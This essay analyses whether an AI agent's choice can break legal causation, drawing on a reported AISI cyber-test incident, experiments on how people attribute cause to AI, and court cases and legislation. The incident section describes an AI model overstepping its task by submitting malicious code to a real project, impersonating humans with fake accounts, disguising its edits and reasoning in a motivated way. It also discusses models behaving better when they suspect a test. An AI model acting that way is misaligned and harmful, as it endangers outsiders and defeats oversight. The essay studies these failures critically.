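In July 2026 an AI model attacked a real software project during a test. Two organisations then studied its conduct in enough detail for us to compare it with Hart and Honoré's conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well models can hack by asking them to break into a simulated computer network and find a hidden piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

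Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) retells Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly put the intended way into the network off limits. Mythos 5 first tried approaches that the rules allowed, but they failed. It then noticed that a test machine contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and concluded that the machine would download a program from there. It chose to attack a project whose maintainers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code and wrote to the maintainers, posing as a human user. When an outside developer warned them, the model used another fake account to vouch for the change. The maintainers never accepted it, and Mythos 5 was still pressing them when the run reached its limit.

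AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. If the maintainers had accepted the code and it had damaged people's computers, AISI and Anthropic would both have been but-for causes, because AISI set the task and Anthropic built the model. On Hart and Honoré's theory, whether either was also an attributive cause would depend largely on whether the model's choice was a voluntary intervening act.

### What did the model know?

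During the attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainers "personas", meaning invented characters the testers had planted as targets. If it believed this, it did not know that it was attacking real people, and its choice was no more informed than B's would be if B poured petrol on the bracken thinking it was water.

AISI (2026) summarised its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported the full results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They tested how much the belief mattered. On a long task, a model periodically condenses its record into a summary and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, for instance that the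 account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue the task, in a simulation with no internet access, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but the attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, the model kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it kept attacking in only 3 of 25.

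Five other models also attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of them, this mismatch between answer and action mostly disappeared when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 showed the mismatch with both questions.

These results show that the model had the relevant facts and could draw the right conclusion when asked, but not that it had drawn that conclusion while attacking. Someone who knows that a colleague is allergic to nuts may still bring a nut cake to the office because the allergy didn't come to mind. In the replays, 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, and the case for calling the choice informed is strongest in those runs.

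Mythos 5 also had bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers. In the most common kind, models inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file written for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated. But another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime and judged, in 18 of 25 runs, that this evidence made it less likely that the maintainer was simulated.

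The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and courts don't usually let a person benefit from it. If a man suspects that a cheap laptop is stolen and deliberately avoids asking, a court may treat him as if he knew. But he has to have suspected the truth, and in many runs the model's written reasoning shows no sign of such suspicion.

Anthropic's replays suggest that the thought of real victims made more difference before the attack than during it. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started early in the run, but in only 13 per cent when Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent, or 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests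 that the attack had acquired "momentum".

This fits AISI's results, because its replays started after the model had begun to target the maintainer. It also suggests that the original decision to attack was poorly informed, since the model probably wouldn't have attacked if it had thought about real victims. The later decisions are harder to excuse, because by then real people had examined the code and objected to it, and Mythos 5 had far more reason to doubt that it was dealing with invented characters.

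Whether the attack was informed is therefore still in dispute. Better evidence would have to come from inside the model, because its written reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour. If researchers found that it internally represented the maintainer as real while it wrote about "personas", its act would be informed and the talk of personas would be a pretext. If it instead represented the maintainer as part of the exercise, it acted by mistake, which is one of Lord Bingham's exceptions.

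Anthropic might bear some responsibility for such a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. If they are right, Anthropic helped cause the error that made the choice uninformed.

### A plan or a malfunction?

The evidence that Mythos 5 acted deliberately is much stronger. It changed its approach whenever someone got in its way, and each change served the same goal, whereas a program with a bug crashes or repeats the same wrong step. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity, although AISI had never told it to deceive anyone. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 called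 the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to put the malicious code back in.

The plan rested on an error, because Mythos 5 had not properly checked that the project had any connection with the test network. The attack was still deliberate, just as a burglar who breaks into the wrong house still breaks in deliberately. The momentum that Anthropic describes doesn't make the attack involuntary either, since Mythos 5 wrote messages to allay suspicion.

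It is less clear what harm the model intended. It was trying to get the hidden data, and nothing suggests that it wanted to hurt the maintainers. But it chose to put malicious code into their project as a means of getting the data, so it intended at least that. Any damage to the project's users would have been a side effect, for which Moore's conditions would require Mythos 5 to have been reckless. It could be reckless about those users only if it realised that they might be real.

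Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description is hard to reconcile with Mythos 5 sincerely believing that the maintainers were characters in an exercise, because an actor who lies to another character on stage is not being dishonest. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's description therefore has a reason to think the attack was informed as well as deliberate.

### A hard task, but no threat

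Nobody threatened Mythos 5, and it did not need to attack the project to escape any danger. AISI had given it a task and advised it not to give up if its first approach failed. Such encouragement, like persuasion, does not make an act unfree.

Hart and Honoré also treated acts done out of duty as unfree. Even if an AI agent has something like a duty to complete its task, AISI's instructions did not require an attack on outsiders, and Mythos 5 could have reported that it could not find the data. The instructions did not specifically forbid an attack either, because AISI had not thought that necessary for models with alignment training.

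A better argument that the choice was not free starts from Glanville Williams's point about pressure that the first party creates. AISI had accidentally set a task that was nearly impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that in seven of the ten Mythos 5 runs with such flawed instructions, the model tried to attack the route that the instructions prohibited. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably do push models towards breaking rules, but it also found unsanctioned behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in only nine of its 43 runs. The set-up made an attack more likely, but the model still had other options.

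AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. This gave the model an opportunity, much as the decorator's unlocked door gave one to the thief, but the thief still chose freely. AISI's decisions do matter to whether it failed in a duty to protect outsiders. It acknowledged that they "enabled the behaviour" to some degree, and Gardner lists "enabling" among the words for contributing to a harm.

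Nobody coerced Mythos 5, so it acted freely in the sense that courts usually mean. Where its drive to finish tasks came from is a separate question, which falls under Moore's condition about motives. Some people will object that a computer program can't choose anything, even when nobody coerces it.

### Free will without feelings

The philosopher Christian List answers this objection in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). On his view, an AI system has free will if we have good explanatory reasons to regard it as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions. An intentional agent acts on something like goals and beliefs. Such a system can have free will even if its underlying program is deterministic. We explain an election by what the voters wanted, not by the movements of the atoms in their bodies, and List thinks we may need the same kind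 of explanation for an AI.

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist, applied similar conditions to two AI agents in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025). One was Voyager, which uses a language model to set itself goals in the video game Minecraft. The other was an imaginary assassin drone. He argued that we can explain what they do only by supposing that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He called this functional free will and did not claim that either agent was conscious.

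Mythos 5 fits the theory well. It used a second account because it was trying to get the change approved and expected an endorsement to help. Describing the arithmetic inside the network would not explain this nearly as well. Anthropic's replays also provide some evidence of control, because editing the model's reasoning changed what it did next.

The best reply is that free will of this kind is not enough to make someone a responsible agent. A four-year-old has goals, chooses between alternatives and controls what she does. Yet if a man leaves a loaded gun within her reach and she shoots somebody, her choice doesn't break the chain of causation from him to the shooting. She doesn't understand well enough what shooting a person means, and she can't yet be relied on to hold back because of what she does understand.

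John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offered a standard for this further ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A responsible agent must regularly recognise reasons for and against acting, including moral reasons, but need only be able to act on them in some circumstances. They made the second requirement weak so that people who often fail to do what they know is right remain responsible.

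By that standard, the evidence about Mythos 5 is mixed. It recognised the moral reasons fairly well when researchers questioned it, but badly in the middle of a task. It could sometimes act on those reasons, since noting possible harm in its reasoning usually prevented the attack from starting. The explicit instruction also stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, although that may show only obedience. Researchers could learn more by varying only the harm to the victim, while keeping the instructions and the chance of success the same. If the model held back more often as the harm grew, it would have much of the self-control that the four-year-old lacks.

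The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that no amount of such evidence would make an algorithm a moral agent. In *Moral zombies* (2021) she compares algorithms with the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, an agent needs to know from experience what pain is.
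2. Algorithms are not sentient, so they have no such experience.
3. Beings that feel nothing cannot value anything. For an algorithm, "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers to show how much each one counts.
4. Beings that do not value anything cannot act for moral reasons.
5. A being that cannot act for moral reasons is not a moral agent.
6. So algorithms are not moral agents.

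Mythos 5's behaviour fits this description uncomfortably well. When the researchers asked, it could state that the attack would harm a real person, but that fact seemed to make no difference when it went back to work. But many people also act against what they say they value, and we don't conclude from this that they feel nothing.

The stronger of two replies to Véliz is that responsibility requires less than she assumes. Courts hold psychopaths responsible because they know what they are doing and can control it, even though they may feel very little for their victims. If an AI reliably refrained from harming people, and did so because they would be harmed, it would have the practical ability that the law requires. Véliz could answer that psychopaths at least have interests of their own, and that an AI of this kind would only be following weights that its makers had given it. The weaker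 reply is that some people born unable to feel physical pain still understand that it is wrong to hurt others. They can reason from fear, grief and humiliation, however, and an entity that had never felt anything would be a much stranger case.

Experiments are unlikely to settle this disagreement. Language models learn from human writing about feelings, so their reports of having feelings prove little. Even if everyone agreed that a model felt nothing, they could still disagree about whether an agent must have feelings to be responsible.

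If Véliz is right, an AI without feelings could not perform a voluntary intervening act. Its choice would be like the four-year-old's, and AISI and Anthropic could not use it to show that they had not caused the damage. They might still have other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen this kind of attack. If List and Martela are right and the AI also has enough moral understanding and self-control, its choice could break the chain, at least for AISI, which did not shape its motives. Even then, AISI might be liable under the very-risk exception if it had a duty to protect outsiders from the models it was testing.

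### Better behaviour in newer models

Mythos 5 acted deliberately and without coercion, but it is doubtful that it was informed or a responsible agent. The much better behaviour of several newer models is relevant to both doubts. According to Bot Mutiny, models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's replays.

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the task. When a model held back, the researchers read its reasoning to find out why.

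| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
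| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate does not always show restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver any code, mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if that had been easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room before the end of the test, so its true rate may be higher.

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may explain the improvement in its newer models. AISI is less sure, because those models are also much more likely to suspect that someone is testing them. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could be dangerous at other times.

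Which explanation is right matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release such a model, but it matters less to whether the model is a responsible agent. A model that holds back because it thinks it is in a test has shown some self-control and some grasp of what its testers consider wrong, just as a driver who slows down only near speed cameras knows the limit and is able to keep to it. If the model holds back because of the harm, it has shown something closer to moral understanding. On either explanation, newer models look more like responsible agents than Mythos 5 does, though not in a way that would satisfy Véliz. If one of them attacked anyway, the case that its choice broke the chain of causation would be stronger.

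The GPT-6 Astra results show why such a model might still fail the informed condition. In 89 per cent of its runs, the model stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It was right, since the whole environment was a simulation, so its attacks are weak evidence of whether it would knowingly harm real people. But models sometimes make the same judgement outside tests, where it is wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model indicated it thought it was in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal traffic, where the work was real. A model that did serious damage because it sincerely took the real world for a test would be mistaken about what it was doing. On Hart and Honoré's theory, its act would then not break the chain, however capable the model was.

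## A fictional bank hack: whom people judge to be the cause

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI can make the kind of choice that breaks a causal chain, but Hart and Honoré held that the law is concerned with "the plain man's notions of causation". If ordinary people treat an AI's choice much as they treat a person's, that is some evidence that the doctrine covers AI. Likewise, lawyers disagree about whether proximate cause is the same as the ordinary concept of causation, and Knobe and Shapiro argue that experiments on the ordinary concept should help to settle the matter.

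### Forest fires and a hired attacker

Psychologists began by testing Hart and Honoré's own examples. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007), in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains*, ran four experiments, one of them on the forest fire that starts with a cigarette in the bracken. According to Summers, participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than a wind that did the same, as Hart and Honoré had expected. They also rated a person who lit the fire as a more important cause than lightning.

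Participants' preference for the person over the wind as the cause of the fire depended more on how far they thought society could control each one, since people can deter arsonists but not the wind. Their judgements of how likely each one made the fire generally failed to predict the preference.

*Selecting explanations from causal chains* (Hilton, McClure and Sutton, 2010), by the same researchers, examines where people stop when they trace a harm back to its cause. In a chain of purely physical events, participants tended to pick the most recent event as the cause. If an earlier link was a human action, they traced the harm through the physical event and back to the person. This suggests a way to test whether people see an AI as machinery or as an agent. Those who see it as machinery should trace the harm through it to whoever set it going, while those who see it as an agent should be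 more inclined to stop at the AI.

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) found that participants rated intentional human acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones. Participants also gave higher ratings to later events than to earlier ones, and to acts whose results were easy to foresee.

*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) includes a story in which Adam tells a hired attacker, Ben, to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Participants rated Ben's causal responsibility at 89.9 and Adam's at 75.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. Hart and Honoré could accept Adam's high rating, because their rule does not cover people who act together. In a further experiment, the researchers varied whether each man wanted Veronica dead. Participants judged Adam more leniently if he had not intended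 her death, and Ben's intention did not affect this.

### Summers's refinements

Summers uses findings like these to make Hart and Honoré's two principles more precise. His main example for abnormality is an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants may take the pens and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated how much they agreed that each person had caused the problem. The professor averaged 2.2 and the assistant −1.2, although both had done what they usually did.

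So people can treat an act as abnormal because it breaks a rule, even if the act is common. Similarly, people seem to call a failure to act a cause when somebody should have acted. An AI company that skipped its safety tests could not expect people to overlook this just because its rivals had skipped theirs.

Psychologists disagree about why people judge the professor to be the cause. Some think that because he broke a rule, people can more easily imagine him leaving the pen where it was. Others think that people blame him first and call him the cause as a result, which Hart and Honoré denied. Summers considers the dispute unsettled. If people start from blame, their answers about causation are partly moral verdicts, and a judge who relies on common sense may unknowingly let dislike of the defendant affect the decision.

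There is less evidence on whether the later agent's act must be "free, deliberate and informed". Experiments support the "informed" requirement, but they conflict on whether the agent must intend the harm itself, a point on which Hart and Honoré changed their minds between editions. When Summers was writing in 2018, nobody had tested the "free" requirement, for instance by asking about people who act in a panic or out of duty.

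### The AI that robbed a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a later paper by Carro and Lagnado (2026), reports five studies with UK and US participants, all based on the same fictional crime. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 as a cause of the losses. They also rated how much each was to blame, how well each could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

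In the first study, 50 people read about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various options and decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated the AI at 80.4 as a cause and Brown at 42.2. Their blame ratings were close to these, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown. When participants explained their answers, they most often mentioned what each party intended or could foresee, followed by autonomy and the breaking of norms.

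This is roughly what Hart and Honoré's theory would predict if an AI's choice counts as a voluntary act, because Brown made a harmless request and the AI then freely did something criminal. But his rating was well above zero, and responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Some people may have given him 30 or 40 points simply because the theft would not have happened without his request, a fact Hart and Honoré would not dispute.

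The second study had three versions, each read by a little over 50 people. One repeated the first story but added that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. Participants again rated the AI higher than Brown as a cause, at 79.5 against 50.9. In another version, Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts. Participants then rated him higher, at 82 against 62.2, although the AI found the security flaws and moved the money.

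In the murder story, by contrast, Ben rated higher than Adam, whose instructions he carried out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a hired attacker can refuse an order, whereas an AI has much less freedom to do so. Participants therefore seem to have traced the theft through the obedient AI to Brown, as people trace a fire spread by wind to whoever lit it. But the AI's rating of 62 seems too high for them to have seen it as a mere tool.

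In the remaining version, Brown asked for nothing. He told the AI about his political projects and his need for funds, and the conversation led the AI to conclude that money would increase its own influence, so it hacked the bank and kept the money in accounts it controlled. Participants rated this AI at 78.1, no higher than the one that had only chosen how to carry out Brown's request. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the two averages are very close.

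This fits Hart and Honoré's theory, in which the robber is the cause because of the free decision to rob the bank, and whose wider aim the robbery served matters much less. If people judged a takeover in the same way, an AI that seized power to follow somebody's instructions would seem as much a cause as one that wanted power for itself.

It is harder to explain why Brown still received 48 points when he had asked for nothing. He was the only human whom participants could rate, and some may have felt that a human must be partly responsible.

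The comparison between the versions also fails to isolate the effect of the AI's choice. When Brown asks only for money instead of ordering the hack, the AI gains a choice, but Brown's request also becomes innocent, and either change could have lowered his rating. A better test would have Brown ask only for money while knowing that the AI has robbed banks before. He would then expect the crime without ordering it, and Hart and Honoré would still call the AI the cause because it chose freely.

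The results also don't help to decide whether any real AI makes free choices. Participants did not have to work that out because the researchers had told them that the AI decided "autonomously", an assurance that the people who investigated Mythos 5's attack on a software project did not have.

### When the AI gives the instructions

The third study reversed the roles. In one version the AI tells Brown to make money quickly, and he decides to hack the bank. In the other it tells him to hack the bank, and he does. The table compares the causal ratings from the second and third studies.

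| Story | Party giving the instruction | Party doing the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | Brown 50.9 | AI 79.5 |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown decides to hack | AI 27.4 | Brown 92.7 |
| Brown orders the hack, and the AI carries it out | Brown 82.0 | AI 62.2 |
| The AI orders the hack, and Brown carries it out | AI 56.3 | Brown 84.4 |

When one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out, participants rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI, whichever role Brown had. When the hacker had chosen to commit the crime, they rated the hacker higher, whether it was Brown or the AI, but the gap was 65 points when the hacker was Brown and 29 when it was the AI.

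People therefore seem to treat an AI's choice as a weaker version of a human one. It shifts responsibility towards the AI, but the human who made the request keeps more of it than an AI does when the roles are reversed. This would fit a public that half accepts that an AI can be an agent.

Alternatively, people may rate an AI lower than a human in any role, so that the gap has little to do with whose choice came last. Carro and Lagnado offer a third explanation, which is that an AI may need a human to set it going, but people think up crimes without help from a chatbot, so the AI's request may seem to add little to Brown's decision. The reversed stories are also rather strange, since the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign. Participants may have had trouble taking it seriously as an instigator.

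### Adding a careless developer

The fourth study, with about 80 people in each group, is the most relevant to the makers of a dangerous AI. In one version, Brown orders the hack. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other version, Brown asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI robs the bank. Here the developer had not done the safety tests that technical standards required, and experts say it could have anticipated the problem with proper tests.

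| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack; the developer ignored its test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| The AI decides to hack; the developer did not test it properly | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |

When the AI made the decision, participants rated the developer slightly above it as a cause, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also blamed the developer significantly more than the AI (82.2 versus 68.5). Of the three parties, only the developer had a causal rating that changed little depending on whether Brown or the AI decided on the crime. An AI's autonomy appears to reduce the causal role people assign to the user who gave it a task, but not the role they assign to a developer who neglected to make it safe.

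The pen experiment helps explain why. Brown broke no rule by asking for money, but the developer failed to do something it was supposed to do. McClure and colleagues' finding about social control also fits, because governments can more easily make developers test their products than stop people from asking chatbots for money.

The situation resembles that in *Stansbie v Troman*, since a developer has a duty to test an AI partly because the AI may do something criminal. The ratings support Lord Hoffmann's view that someone who neglects such a duty is a cause of the harm, at least as a description of how people talk. The support is limited because participants had no separate scale for "made it possible", so anyone who thought the developer had merely let the theft happen could record this only by rating the developer highly as a cause.

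The study also included no version of the story with a careful developer, so we can't tell how much of the 81.8 was for neglecting the tests and how much was for making the AI at all. If a careful developer still scored 60, people would be holding it responsible largely for creating the AI, whereas a score of 20 would suggest that most of the 81.8 was for negligence. We therefore don't know from this study how people would judge a company that takes every precaution and still loses control of its AI.

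The developer's knowledge seems to have had little effect on how much participants saw it as a cause. They thought the developer who ignored its test results could foresee the outcome much better than the one who never ran proper tests (80.8 against 61.7), but they rated the two about equally as causes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because only the first developer's story also included a criminal user.

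### Did the developer take responsibility away from the user?

Carro and Lagnado also conclude that adding a developer reduced the responsibility people assigned to the user, Brown, but not to the AI. In the stories where the AI decided to hack, Brown's causal rating was 50.9 without a developer and 38.1 with one. Carro and Lagnado think a new human in the chain affects only how people judge the other humans.

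The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The two figures come from different groups of people who read slightly different stories. The story without a developer mentioned Brown's political campaign, while the other left it out. In the first study, which also left out the campaign, Brown's rating was 42.2, only about four points higher than with the developer. The AI's rating was also somewhat lower with a developer. That drop was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference between it and the drop in Brown's rating when the two were compared directly.

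The fifth study had no developer, but it described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, Brown's rating was only 25.0, lower than in the study with the developer. No new person had entered the story, so a drop in the user's rating need not mean that participants have found another human to hold responsible. Describing more of what happened after the user's request may be enough to lower the rating. A company that explains its system to a jury component by component could therefore make the person at the start of the chain seem less important.

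In the same study, participants rated the tool at 78.4 and the language model at 68.7, even though the language model had worked out the plan. They seem to have given extra weight to the component closest to the theft, as we would expect from Lagnado and Channon's results.

None of the five studies told participants to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, and the participants did not do so. In the story where the AI robbed the bank and the developer had not tested it properly, the three average causal ratings add up to 193. Participants rated both the AI and its developer as major causes of the theft. This agrees with the philosophers who deny that one agent's guilt reduces another's, and it fits badly with any version of Hart and Honoré's rule under which a harm has only one attributive cause.

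### From the bank to a takeover

Carro and Lagnado believe that their results run counter to the "responsibility gap", the idea that once an AI is autonomous enough, the people who deploy it may no longer be responsible for what it does. Their results do count against the idea as a prediction about whom the public will hold responsible. But philosophers who worry about the gap usually mean that it would be unfair to blame people for something they could not control, and a survey of whom people blame can't show that the blame is fair.

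Ordinary judgement still counts for more here than it would in physics, because the idea of an attributive cause depends on how people ascribe harms. But the majority can be wrong about a particular case, because people can misapply their own concept, for example by calling something a cause because they blame it. The cause and blame ratings in these studies were often within a few points of each other, but participants rated the AI that obeyed Brown's order at 62.2 for cause and only 47.4 for blame, so they could distinguish the two when they had reason to.

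No version of the story combined a developer that knew of the danger with an AI that chose the crime itself, the two features that matter most in a foreseen takeover. When the developer knew of the danger, the AI was following a criminal's orders, and when the AI chose the crime, the developer had never tested it properly. In the kind of takeover people now worry about, the developers would have heard that the AI might turn on people of its own accord and released it anyway. Participants probably wouldn't rate such a developer much below 80, but these studies didn't test that case.

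Stealing money from a bank account is also a small and reversible harm compared with human extinction. Participants judged the crime as members of a public that would survive it and could punish somebody for it. They might judge causes differently if the harm left nobody to punish, particularly if McClure and colleagues are right that people favour causes that society can control.

Participants were also asked only about individual parties. Brown, the developer and the bank's customers were all human, but nobody asked participants whether humans in general had caused the theft. Someone could rate the developer at 82 without thinking that humanity had caused it.

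## California and England: the defence that the AI acted on its own

Few defendants have tried to blame an AI in court. The best-known attempt was Air Canada's in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt relied on this and paid $1,630.36 for flights to Toronto and back. Air Canada did not allow retroactive applications, as another page of its website explained, and it refused a refund.

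Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission", and Air Canada never explained its reasoning. Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

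We can learn little from the decision about whether an AI's choice can break a causal chain. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, but nobody suggested that it had chosen to mislead Moffatt. The airline's argument would also have failed if a human had given the answer, because employers are liable for wrongs employees commit at work. The only free choice in the case was Moffatt's decision to buy the tickets, which was not an informed one because it was based on the chatbot's wrong answer.

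### California bans the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars people and companies that "developed, modified, or used" an AI from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still raise any other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and present evidence that other people or organisations were at fault.

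Suppose the bank in Carro and Lagnado's story sued the AI's developer in California. The developer could not defend itself by saying that the AI had thought of the crime and carried it out on its own. The developer could still argue that the bank lost the money in some other way, that nobody could have foreseen the hack, or that the bank had neglected its own security.

A developer's lawyer might try to revive the banned defence by arguing that the AI's decision was so unexpected that it was a superseding cause. The Act does not settle whether this argument is the banned defence or permitted evidence about foreseeability. On the most natural reading, the developer may argue that the hack was unforeseeable, but gains nothing from the fact that the AI chose it. The AI's choice would then have the same effect as a hurricane, which, on Hart and Honoré's theory, does not break the chain of causation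 for someone who knew it was coming.

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for a June hearing, records the main objection to it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood why legislators wanted to stop defendants from escaping liability by blaming an AI. But they feared the bill would lead courts to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee answered that the bill only prevented defendants from asserting that "AI caused the harm on its own". Plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case, and defendants could still present evidence against it.

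The committee's summary of the bill at that stage includes no clause protecting such evidence. The final Act has one, and it covers the three subjects the business groups listed, so they seem to have won most of what they asked for. They gave up little in return, since the committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with the banned defence, and its one example of an attempt was Air Canada's.

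### England: an AI compared with a child

No English court has yet decided whether an AI's act can break the chain. The closest guidance is the *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that explains how English law applies to new technology. The statement was published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court (2026), the barristers' chambers of one of its six authors. It covers harm that nobody set out to cause. It does not bind judges, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that they will probably consider it.

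The statement starts from the fact that an AI has no legal personality, so a victim cannot sue it. This sometimes helps the companies that use AI. In *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a barrister explains that vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' wrongs, applies only if another person committed the wrong. If a company's human employee carelessly deletes another firm's files, the company has to pay even if it trained and supervised the employee well. If its AI agent deletes them, the other firm will usually have to show that some human was careless, for instance in choosing or testing the AI. There are exceptions. A hospital, for example, can't escape its duty to treat patients safely by blaming an AI tool.

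The Taskforce still expects developers and deployers to be liable in most cases where an AI causes harm on its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons' news report *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that liability is "highly likely", "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on what the AI could do and how closely somebody supervised it or should have.

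The Taskforce takes a different view of people who misuse an AI. It thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for what a "bad actor" does with its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. So a criminal's choice to order an AI to rob a bank will usually protect the developer, but an AI's own choice to rob one usually won't. This is close to applying Hart and Honoré's rule for humans to the criminal and their hurricane rule to the AI. The rule for humans has similar exceptions, such as the one that made the decorator liable for the theft.

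According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose AI to a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will use its knives for violent crime. The firm doubts the comparison because people could do far more widespread damage with an AI than with a knife.

The Taskforce treats the AI's own choice differently because it compares the AI to a child. As Mandagere reports it, courts usually hold that a child's act doesn't break the chain of causation, even when it is deliberate and voluntary. For example, a shopkeeper who sells fireworks to a six-year-old can't avoid responsibility for a burnt shed by arguing that the boy meant to light them, because the boy is not yet a responsible agent.

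The comparison with a child fits an AI like Mythos 5 fairly well, since it acted deliberately but may not have understood that its targets were real people. It fits an AI capable of taking over the world less well, because such an AI would have to understand the consequences of its actions better than most adults, whereas a six-year-old doesn't know how quickly a shed burns. The AI could be childlike only in its moral understanding or self-control, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI could have either. A sixteen-year-old's choice also counts for more than a six-year-old's, so if AI systems became responsible agents, the comparison would no longer explain why their choices don't break the chain of causation.

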